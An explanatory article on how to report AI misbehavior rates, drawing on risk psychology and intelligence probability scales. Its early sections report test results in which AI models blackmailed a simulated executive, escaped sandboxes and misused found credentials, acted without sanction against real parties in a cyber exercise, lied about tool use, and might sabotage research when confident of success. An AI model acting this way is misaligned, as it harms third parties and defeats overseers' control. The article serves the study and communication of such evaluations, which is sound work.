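# How to report AI misbehavior rates so that readers can tell one percent from fifty percent

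## What a misbehavior rate is and what readers do with it

A misbehavior rate, or propensity rate, is the share of test runs, or of real interactions, in which an AI model does a specified unwanted thing under stated conditions. For example, the model might deceive its user, blackmail an executive in a simulated company, or use a password without permission. Companies that build large AI models and outside bodies that test them both publish these rates. Developers include them in system cards (the technical documents that accompany a new model), risk reports and research blogs, where journalists, customers and regulators find them.

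Published misbehavior rates range from less than one in 100,000 to more than nine in ten. A reader who forms the same opinion of a model at either end of that range has learned very little from the number, and this may be partly because of how the writer presented it.

### Capability and propensity

Safety testing long focused on models' capabilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) roughly defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model's propensities are its behavioral tendencies. A model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains has the capability without the propensity.

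The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of the model of that name, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that "emerge without being explicitly taught", so evaluators have to find them by watching what the model does. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what models can do. Part of the difficulty is that a capability test comes with a standard of success, whereas for a propensity test somebody must first decide which behaviors count. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, when the term was only months old, notes that this boundary is harder to draw and harder for others to reproduce.

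Capability and propensity can also be hard to separate. A model may score low on sabotage because it lacks the skill to carry it out, or misreport a document because it could not follow it. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) addresses this by reporting a capability reference alongside its misbehavior rates. In its tests of information distortion, the reference is the share of runs in which the model completed the task faithfully, so readers can check that a model that distorted the information was able to report it accurately.

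A capability result is close to a yes or no. If a model breaks out of a locked-down computer environment once in a hundred attempts, it can break out, and further attempts add little to that finding. For propensity, the frequency matters. The same escape is then a rate of 1%, and a model with a rate of 50% would escape fifty times as often.

### How evaluators produce a rate

To measure a misbehavior rate, an evaluator writes a scenario with instructions, some files or emails, some tools, and an opportunity to misbehave. The evaluator then runs the model through the scenario *n* times. Each complete trial is called a run. Runs differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same scenario can end in a refusal one time and a threat the next. A grader, often a second AI model working from written criteria, labels each run as misbehavior or not. If the grader labels *k*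 runs as misbehavior, the rate is *k*/*n*.

For example, in the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs. So *k* is 9, *n* is 43, and the rate is 21%.

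The arithmetic is trivial, but several choices behind it can move the result a long way.

A misbehavior rate depends partly on what counts as misbehavior, so the same test can honestly be reported with very different rates. Anthropic's Siren test puts models to work in deliberately weakened sandboxes (a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach) and leaves something useful outside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1.6% when only cases in which the models went on to misuse the credentials or files they found there are counted.

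Some graders give a score instead of a yes-or-no label, so someone has to choose the threshold that counts as a yes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It isn't misbehavior in itself, though it can change how a model behaves. Anthropic defined scores of 6 or higher to mean that the evidence connects the awareness to something the model chose to do. A threshold of 5 or 7 could give a different percentage for the same transcripts.

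The denominator of a misbehavior rate is the number and kind of cases in which the evaluator counts misbehavior. These may be repeated runs of one scenario, many different scenarios, or single replies in real conversations. Confusing them changes what the rate means, even if the number stays the same. For example, Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate came from 100 runs of one scenario, written so that blackmail looked like the only way out. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the model had resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as "96% of tested scenarios", which would mean that nearly every situation the evaluators devised had produced misconduct.

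An average over scenarios also depends on which scenarios were included. Suppose a model misbehaves in 90% of runs in one scenario and never in nine others. Its average is 9%, a rate it shows in none of the ten, and removing that one scenario would bring the average to zero. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that propensity testing in general tends to reduce behavior to a single statistic that is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* computes a rate for each pairing of one model with one scenario before averaging, which at least keeps the separate rates visible.

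Misbehavior rates for different models, behaviors and conditions have differed by a factor of about 100,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.2 produced extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies (0.0008%) and its successor GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools in about 0.2%. Loupia reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in 25.8% of Siren tests. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs.

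The two ChatGPT figures are deployment rates, which describe ordinary use. The sandbox and blackmail figures are stress-test rates. The evaluators built those scenarios to provoke the behavior, so a high rate partly reflects how well they succeeded. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the models.

### The binary reading

Many readers turn a misbehavior rate into a yes or a no, so that 1% and 50% lead to the same judgment. This binary reading comes in two forms that err in opposite directions.

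Alarmed readers take any rate above zero to mean "the model does this", and press coverage of the blackmail study often reads the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* covered 16 models, whose blackmail rates in the main comparison ranged from about zero to 96%, with some at 9 and 10%. Anthropic's summary said that models from all developers had resorted to malicious behavior "in at least some cases", which is accurate but doesn't convey the range. VentureBeat dropped that qualifier and reported that models from every major provider "demonstrated a willingness to actively sabotage their employers". Fortune (2025) recalled that a Claude model had "made headlines for resorting to blackmail", which would have been just as true at a rate of 1%.

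Reassured readers take any small rate to mean that the model does not misbehave. Anthropic reported, in a document on its model Mythos 5.1, that one class of unwanted action had occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That allows for up to 100 cases in every million completions, though readers can easily round it to never. They are even more likely to make this mistake when the count is zero. AISI found no instances of research sabotage in the three Claude models it tested, but added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

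Sample size matters here too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used roughly 100,000 conversations per model, a very large sample for the field. They calculate that a behavior needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. A much rarer behavior can easily be missed entirely.

Readers have some reason to treat a misbehavior rate as a yes-or-no answer. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, and decisions are often binary too, such as whether to deploy a model. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* envisages rules that might require a developer to show that a model's propensity for dangerous action is below a threshold. But applying a threshold requires knowing how high the rate is. If the threshold is 5%, a model at 1% passes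 and a model at 50% fails. A reader who is alarmed by any rate above zero has in effect set the threshold at zero without deciding to, and a reader who is reassured has set it somewhere above the reported rate.

Habits from capability testing may contribute to this misreading. One success there shows that a model *can* do something, so a reader used to such results could easily take one misbehavior as showing that it *will*. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe their sandbox work as a move from "can it escape" to "will it?", but the second question must also include "how often, and under what conditions" before it can be answered with a rate.

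### Frequency, degree of belief and risk of harm

The word "probability" also confuses readers, because a safety document may use it for three different things within a few pages.

A propensity rate is the frequency of a behavior over repeated runs. Anyone with the same model and scenario can repeat the runs and check it.

A degree of belief is about a single event or state of affairs, which is either real or not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section headed "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Such misalignment would mean that a model has seriously bad tendencies in most situations and that every test missed them. There is no series of trials in which this was true 3% of the time, so "very unlikely" describes how strongly Anthropic's staff believe, after weighing the evidence, that it is false.

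Risk of harm depends on how often the misbehavior occurs, how bad its results are and what safeguards are in place, so frequent misbehavior can still carry a low risk. The same document argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". The August report covers Mythos 5, the model with the 25.8% misuse rate in the later sandbox test. That percentage alone would not refute the August judgment, because frequent misuse of a planted file in a sealed test may do no damage. A very low frequency does not guarantee safety either. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

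If a model misbehaved in 1% of runs, and its next run will take place in exactly the same circumstances, then 1% is a sensible degree of belief that it will misbehave in that run. If the circumstances differ, readers need a separate reason to think the rate will still apply. Williams and colleagues tried to supply one by replaying real conversations through a model before its release, using the resulting frequencies as forecasts, and later comparing them with the released model's behavior. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the researchers still present them as conditional on the traffic they had sampled.

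This affects how much AI developers can borrow from fields that have worked on communicating probability for longer. Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change both use verbal probability scales, which are published lists that give each probability word a numerical range. They made these scales mainly to express degrees of belief. An analyst who calls it unlikely that a government will fall this year is describing a single case, as are climate scientists who call a given amount of warming likely by 2100.

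Frequencies and degrees of belief have much in common. Both run from 0 to 1, and the word "unlikely" leaves readers to guess the number for either one. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5 to 20%)", can remedy this for both.

The treatment of repetition does not carry over from intelligence analysis. A forecast about one government needs no denominator, but a rate is close to meaningless without one. A word that suits a single run can also be badly wrong for a month of use. At a rate of 1%, misbehavior in the next run is very unlikely, but at least one case in 1,000 independent runs is almost certain. A developer who borrows a scale from intelligence analysis therefore has to specify whether the word applies to one run, one user's year, or everything the model will do before it is replaced.

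A fairly simple way to test any reporting format is to give two groups of readers the same account of a behavior, with a rate of 1% in one version and 50% in the other. The format works if the two groups judge and act differently, and by a sensible amount. The test should ask about judgment and action separately, because readers may rate the 50% model as much more worrying than the 1% model and still refuse both access to the company's email.

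A reader can respond sensibly to a fifty-fold difference in rate without being fifty times as worried. Making the same decision at both rates can also be reasonable, because some behavior is grave enough to justify refusing the model at either rate. The test is most informative when the misbehavior is moderately serious and the amount of use is stated, since fifty times as many incidents should then affect what a reader does.

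## Why people read a graded risk as a yes or no

Psychologists have at least four explanations for why people respond so weakly to differences in probability, and more than one may apply to the same reader. But the explanations predict different reactions to learning that a model used blackmail in 1% of runs, so a writer who relies on the wrong one may fix something that wasn't causing the misreading.

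### Probability weighting

Prospect theory is an account of how people choose between gambles. Someone who wanted the best average result would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. According to prospect theory, people instead multiply the value by a decision weight, which is higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is moderate or large.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the weight w of a loss with probability p:

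w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

An exponent δ of 1 leaves probabilities as they are, and a lower exponent distorts them more. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent by having 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, which showed what each gamble was worth to them. For losses, the median exponent was 0.69.

For a 1% chance, p^δ is about 0.042 and (1 − p)^δ is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.04. The same steps for a 50% chance give a weight of about 0.45, which is about eleven times the weight for a 1% chance, although the probability is fifty times as high.

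The weight in the formula also changes fastest near the ends of the scale. Going from 0 to 1% adds 0.04 to the weight, but going from 50 to 51% adds only about 0.006. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, which means that people treat impossibility and certainty as boundaries, and a change matters less to them the farther it is from either one.

If worry follows these weights, a 1% blackmail rate will worry people about four times as much as it should, and a 50% rate slightly less than it should. Readers would still find the 50% model eleven times as worrying as the 1% model, so this distortion is much milder than reading the risk as a yes or no.

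The formula is least reliable where many misbehavior rates lie. Tversky and Kahneman report a reasonable fit only between 5% and 95%, and they note that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. This could explain why a small rate alarms some readers and reassures others, but it doesn't predict how a given reader will react. Their own data depart from the formula at 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, whereas the formula, combined with their curve for the value of money, implies about $5. For a 50% chance, the median student's figure was $89, about 30 times as much, and the formula implies about $82.

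The students' losses were also hypothetical. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre used real losses of up to €90 and found that people tended to avoid fair gambles with an 80% chance of loss. Under prospect theory, people should seek risk in such cases, so the weights for high probabilities are open to doubt too.

If weighting is the problem, writers can do the multiplication for their readers by stating how many incidents to expect in a given amount of use. Drawing readers' attention to the rate may also help. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) connects the distortion of probabilities to how people divide their attention. Tiede, Bjälkebring and Peters (2022), in *Numeracy, numeric attention, and number use in judgment and choice*, report that in its experiments people who attended more to probabilities were more sensitive to them, and that shifting their attention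 changed that sensitivity. This suggests that the end of a long paragraph about a threatening email is a bad place for a rate.

### Strong feelings

In prospect theory, the weight people give an outcome depends only on its probability, so a 1% chance of a fine and a 1% chance of an electric shock get the same weight. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that the weights differ when one outcome stirs much more feeling than the other.

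*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants imagined facing some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Other participants, who faced a $20 penalty instead of a shock, would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

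The weighting formula gives a ratio of about 24 for those two probabilities, which roughly fits the result for money but is far from the 1.4 found for shocks. People would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a near-certain one, so the likelihood of the shock had little effect on what they would pay. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Sunstein and Zeckhauser later found that the payment people demanded for accepting a shock did not differ between a 1% and a 100% chance.

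One reason may be that dread comes from picturing the outcome, and the picture is the same at any probability. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues call such immediate reactions anticipatory emotions and distinguish them from the emotions people expect to feel if the outcome occurs.

Vivid wording can also make people respond less to the size of a risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, Harvard students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of one in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of one in a million. When the description said the cancer was gruesome and ate away at the internal organs, the averages were $250 and $211. One group had only 13 students, so these averages are rough.

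Outrage may matter more than fear with AI misbehavior, since few readers of a safety report expect the model to blackmail them personally. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a 1998 study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman that compared radiation from nuclear waste, for which people blame somebody, with radon in their own basements. Outrage affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

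McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer an explanation that relies less on emotion. They suggest that people are less sensitive to probability when facing a 1% chance of a shock than a 1% chance of losing $20 because a shock has no number to multiply by the probability. In one of their experiments, people who had first put a price on an item were as sensitive to probability for the item as for money. However, the items were ordinary consumer goods, which arouse little feeling.

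*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) tested this objection on 82 students at the University of Basel. The students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, including fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then made 44 choices between medicines that carried some chance of a side effect, and 44 matching choices in which they risked losing the amounts they had named instead. A student who would pay 15 francs to avoid fever might face a 15% chance of fever in one task and a 15% chance of losing 15 francs in the other.

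If only the value of the outcomes mattered, students would have made the same choices in both tasks, but they did so in 55% of cases, little better than chance. Half of the students saw the price printed beside the side effect. If the missing price had caused the mismatch, showing it should have made their choices more consistent, but it made no detectable difference.

Suter and colleagues also asked which rule best described each student. Among students who saw no prices beside the side effects, a version of prospect theory fitted 95% in the money task but only 29% in the medicine task. In the medicine task, another 31% fitted a rule of avoiding the worse outcome regardless of its probability, and 40% fitted neither. Based on the average values estimated for this group, a 50% chance has about four times the weight of a 1% chance when the loss is money, but only 1.6 times when it is a side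 effect. Individual students varied widely.

Explanations other than feeling are still possible. Students found the side effects only somewhat more upsetting than losing money, at 6.3 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale, and Suter and colleagues concede that the two tasks differed in other ways. They also found that, within the money task, students were less sensitive to probability when the losses were more upsetting. But those losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15.

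This explanation predicts that people would react almost as strongly to a 1% blackmail rate as to a 50% one, but would still tell the two rates apart for a dull failure such as saving a file in the wrong format. The remedy is to separate the vivid episode from the rate, for example by giving the rate first and putting the model's threatening message in an appendix. The writer should still call the behavior blackmail, because a euphemism would hide how serious it is. Long reassurance may backfire, because Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite evidence that discussing a small risk raises people's concern even when most of the discussion is trustworthy assurance that harm is very unlikely.

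### Some or none

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people who read a number form both a verbatim representation, such as "1%", and a gist, which is the simple meaning they draw from it. The simplest gist is a category, such as "some risk" or "no risk", and people tend to decide based on gist.

*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* applies this theory to the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Replacing the 89% chance of $1 million in both options with an 89% chance of nothing leaves a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people then prefer the $5 million gamble. In the original choice, only the gamble could leave the person with nothing. According to the theory,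 people see the contrast between something and nothing as a difference in kind, so a 1% chance of nothing is enough to create it.

Prospect theory can also explain the Allais paradox, so distinguishing the two theories requires a test on which their predictions differ. Researchers have used a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain program, but they tend to choose the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths, with 400 certain to die. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people prefer the certain program because they compare "some saved" with "none saved", and they switch because they compare "some die" with "none die".

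Deleting the half of the gamble that mentions a zero should therefore remove the effect, even though readers can easily work out the missing half. DeKay (2026) reviews the experiments in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* and finds that the effect typically disappears with that deletion and grows when experimenters delete the other half. But DeKay's own experiment, with 1,697 American adults, also found an effect when both programs were described completely, where the theory predicts none. The contrast between some and none evidently influences people's choices but doesn't fully explain them.

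According to this theory, readers remember both 1% and 50% as "it blackmails people", and 0% as "it doesn't". The theory also allows for an ordinal gist, such as "more" or "less", so a reader who sees both rates could still remember that one model does it more. Readers who round 0.01% down to zero remember it as "it doesn't".

The dividing line can also be much higher. *How Uncertainty Influences Lay People's Attitudes and Risk Perceptions* describes focus groups on genetic testing in which many participants preferred a "50% rule". They read anything above 50% as high and tried to be hopeful about lower figures, at least when an effective treatment existed. A reader with this habit would see a 51% blackmail rate as high but group a 49% rate with a 1% rate. Focus groups can't show how common the habit is.

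Fuzzy-trace theory implies that a writer should supply a gist that includes the size of the risk, since readers will form a gist anyway. *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* describes a bowel cancer screening leaflet that did this by printing "most people" together with "98 out of 100". A report on blackmail by an AI could similarly say "rarely, in 1 of 100 runs".

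### Numbers without a comparison

The psychologist Christopher Hsee's work on evaluability starts from the observation that people often do not know whether a number is good or bad. A shopper who reads that a dishwasher uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year may understand the unit but not know whether that figure is good. People find such a number easier to use when they evaluate options side by side, because they can compare one with another. In slides for the National Cancer Institute (2020), Ellen Peters adds that people are more likely to use information they can easily place on a scale from good to bad.

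A misbehavior rate is hard to evaluate because few readers know what rate is normal for AI models, how much it varies between tests, or what rate a regulator would accept. Blackmail itself is much easier for them to judge, so a 1% blackmail rate given without any comparison may have little influence on their opinion.

Telling readers how good or bad a number is can help them use it. *Bringing meaning to numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments that added boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of health-care quality. In one, participants rated a hospital from three indicators, and the quality scores influenced their judgments more when the labels were present. The scores were all on a scale from 0 to 100, which might seem to need no explanation, and the same could be said of a percentage of runs.

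Tiede and colleagues tested verbal labels on less familiar numbers by asking 548 people online to rate products such as washing machines on a seven-point scale. They varied one important attribute from bad to fair to excellent. Each step up raised the rating by 0.63 points when participants saw only numbers, and by 0.98 points when each number also had a verbal label.

The labels also made participants spend less time looking at the numbers, 2.6 seconds per product instead of 4.7. Because the labels and numbers always agreed, the experiment cannot show which of them people used. If readers rely only on the label, whoever chose the category boundaries has made much of the judgment for them.

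Category boundaries can also distort judgments. If "good" begins at 75%, hospitals at 74% and 76% get different labels, while two hospitals much farther apart may share one. In another of the 2009 experiments, participants liked two health plans about equally when they saw only numbers, but when they also saw labels, they favored the plan that had an attribute in a better category. A developer could exploit this by setting the boundary for "low" just above its own model's rate.

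Evaluability predicts that readers who see only a 1% blackmail rate will react much like readers who see only a 50% rate, and that readers who see both will react differently to each. A report can remedy this by printing a comparison, such as the previous model's rate in the same test, or a label whose boundaries the developer set before seeing the result.

### Differences in numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers measure it with questions such as "If the chance of winning a television on a game show is 1 in 1,000, what percentage of contestants will win one?" Tiede and colleagues recruited product raters, who averaged about 3.5 correct answers out of seven. Readers who cannot convert 1 in 1,000 to 0.1% will struggle with a misbehavior rate of "less than 0.01%".

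Tiede and colleagues also review earlier work on numeracy. Highly numerate patients judged a cancer treatment more beneficial when they saw better survival statistics for it, whereas less numerate patients hardly responded to the statistics. Less numerate people also gave more weight to stories about individuals. If a safety report contains both a blackmail rate and a transcript of the blackmail, readers may therefore form different impressions depending on which they relied on.

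*Numeracy and decision making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006) found that numerate readers tended to draw stronger or more precise feelings from numbers and comparisons between numbers, so they are not simply less emotional. These feelings usually helped them but sometimes led to worse decisions.

In the product-rating experiment, labels did not help less numerate people more than others, although Tiede and colleagues had expected them to. In two further experiments, with 187 and 399 participants, some choices were between a product with the better average score and one with the better labels. More numerate participants relied more on the figures. If a report's label and rate conflict, its readers may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

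### Telling the explanations apart on AI material

These experiments asked people about money, shocks, illness, hospitals and household products. Their results apply to a model's blackmail rate only if people treat misconduct by software similarly. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* is closer to AI. It tested whether a tutorial based on fuzzy-trace theory helps people make decisions with an automated system's output, but that is a different task from judging how often the system misbehaves.

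An experiment could compare how people react to AI misbehavior rates of 1% and 50%. Some participants would read one rate alone and others would read both. Half would read about blackmail and half about a dull failure that does the same practical harm. If evaluability is the main cause, seeing both rates should restore most of the difference in reactions for either behavior. If strong feeling is the main cause, participants should distinguish the rates for the dull failure but react to them about the same way for blackmail, even when they see both. If probability weighting is the only cause, reactions to the two rates should differ substantially in every condition.

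To test fuzzy-trace theory, the experiment would also need a rate of zero. If judgments changed much more between 0 and 1% than between 1 and 50%, that would suggest that readers had stored the rate as "some" or "none". Prospect theory predicts a larger change between 1 and 50%, because the weight it gives a probability rises by about 0.41 over that range and by only 0.04 between 0 and 1%.

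## Scales that tie probability words to numbers

Research on gist and evaluability suggests giving readers a word along with a rate, such as "rarely, in 1 of 100 runs". The word helps only if the writer and the reader mean roughly the same thing by it. In 1951, US intelligence analysts discovered that they disagreed among themselves about what their probability words meant.

### Kent's table

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told senior officials in a joint estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was a member of the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor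 of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what odds of an attack they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the 29th his office had produced, and he wondered whether the board had really agreed on any of them.

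Kent and his colleague Max Foster first separated events that could be given odds from events that could not. They reserved the word "possible" for an important event that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They also banned adjectives in front of it, including "serious". Kent wrote that it is possible for any horse in a race of ten to win, even one with three legs.

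Kent and Foster drew up a table for events that could be given odds. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but abandoned this version because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the words would not have conveyed them to readers. They then started with the numbers and defined five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

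This table has no phrase for the range between 12 and 20%. Its lowest band stops at 2%, and the only entry below that is "impossibility" at zero. An analyst forecasting an invasion would rarely need to go lower, but an evaluator with a misbehavior rate of 1% would find no word for it.

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table, some laughed at it, and some opposed it on principle. He called this last group the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". One poet accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which let a writer hint at odds without committing to any. Kent considered this fudging, but he conceded that many readers are poets too. Such readers take only a general feeling from a text and miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word.

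Kent gave up hope of printing the table in the back of every estimate. Even without the poets, he thought, using only its five phrases would have made the prose unbearable, and writers kept adding synonyms. The director of central intelligence apparently introduced "we believe" early on in a handwritten revision, and nobody was in a position to tell him that it broke the rules.

He also noticed a problem the table could not solve. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than intended. An AI developer who called a 3% blackmail rate "very unlikely" would have the same problem.

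### Wark's survey

Kent's table recorded what two people thought the words should mean. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark studied how analysts and their readers already understood them. He collected questionnaires from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions. For each one, they chose a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or marked that no number applied. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most frequent one.

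Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this standard. Analysts agreed most on "almost certainly," which 99% of them placed within 10 points of 90%. Their answers centered on 75% for "probably" and 20% for "unlikely." "Serious possibility" failed because only 49% of analysts came within 10 points of the most frequent answer. Their answers had two peaks and mostly ranged from 25 to 95%, so analysts still disagreed about the phrase more than a decade after the confusion of 1951.

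Policy officers tended to assign lower odds than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most frequent answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. For "undoubtedly", it was 100% among analysts and 90% among policy officers. The policy officers were evidently discounting what the analysts told them, though only slightly for these phrases.

The survey is much less informative about small probabilities. The lowest option above zero was 10%, so respondents could not say that a phrase meant 1%. "Some slight chance" centered on 10%, but that may only reflect the available options. Wark also suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the form. Of the 303 who returned it, only one rejected numbers for every probability expression.

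### The scales in use today

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to express likelihoods using one of two sets of seven terms. One set runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and the other from "remote" to "nearly certain". The directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets, and those who do must state that both refer to the same probabilities.

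British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, whose current version is in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Its designers drew on academic research and tried to match its numerical ranges to what an average reader understands by the probability words.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The table below gives the main terms of all three scales, with the American terms taken from the first of the two American sets.

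| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | Climate likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
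| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

All three scales were still in force in 2026, as far as public documents show. ODNI's amendments to Directive 203 since 2015 concern analysts' training and the role of an ombudsman, not the probability terms. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes changes to other directives as late as March 2025 but no replacement for Directive 203. The UK page dates from March 2025. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for workshops that February, still cites the 2010 note. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb, Mastrandrea and colleagues,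 also uses the existing guidance.

The same word can mean different things on these scales. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An AI developer who writes "unlikely" therefore needs to print the range or at least name the scale.

The bands also fit together differently. The American ones share endpoints, so exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ones leave gaps, one of which contains 50%, although the ranges are only approximate. The climate bands are nested, so anything "exceptionally unlikely" is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that there are a few extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0 to 5%.

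Nested probability ranges can be useful. A scientist who knows only that a probability is below 10% can truthfully call it "very unlikely" without claiming that it is above 1%. Evaluators are often in this position after a test finds no misbehavior, because the result may rule out a high rate without showing how low the true rate is.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four, and argues that forecasters of human behavior cannot make such fine distinctions. The analyst had written and edited thousands of assessments, and recalls that very few used the directive's framework. This is one person's experience, but like Kent's, it shows that publishing a scale does not ensure that anyone follows it.

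### Likelihood and confidence

Two estimates can give the same likelihood but differ in confidence, which is how good the evidence for each estimate is. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, and one more result will hardly change that estimate. If two football teams are about to play and nobody knows anything about either, the chance that the first team will do better may also be 50%, but news of a single injury could change that estimate a lot.

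Directive 203 separates likelihood from confidence partly because US agencies had used confidence language without explaining it. A paper from the National Intelligence University cites the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs as an example. That estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty or confidence. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

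The ban is useful because a sentence such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. A reader may remember the word "high" and attach it to the attack, or may combine the two expressions into one probability. Kent worked through a version of the second mistake, in which "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%. "We believe it is likely" would then mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which almost no writer of that phrase intends.

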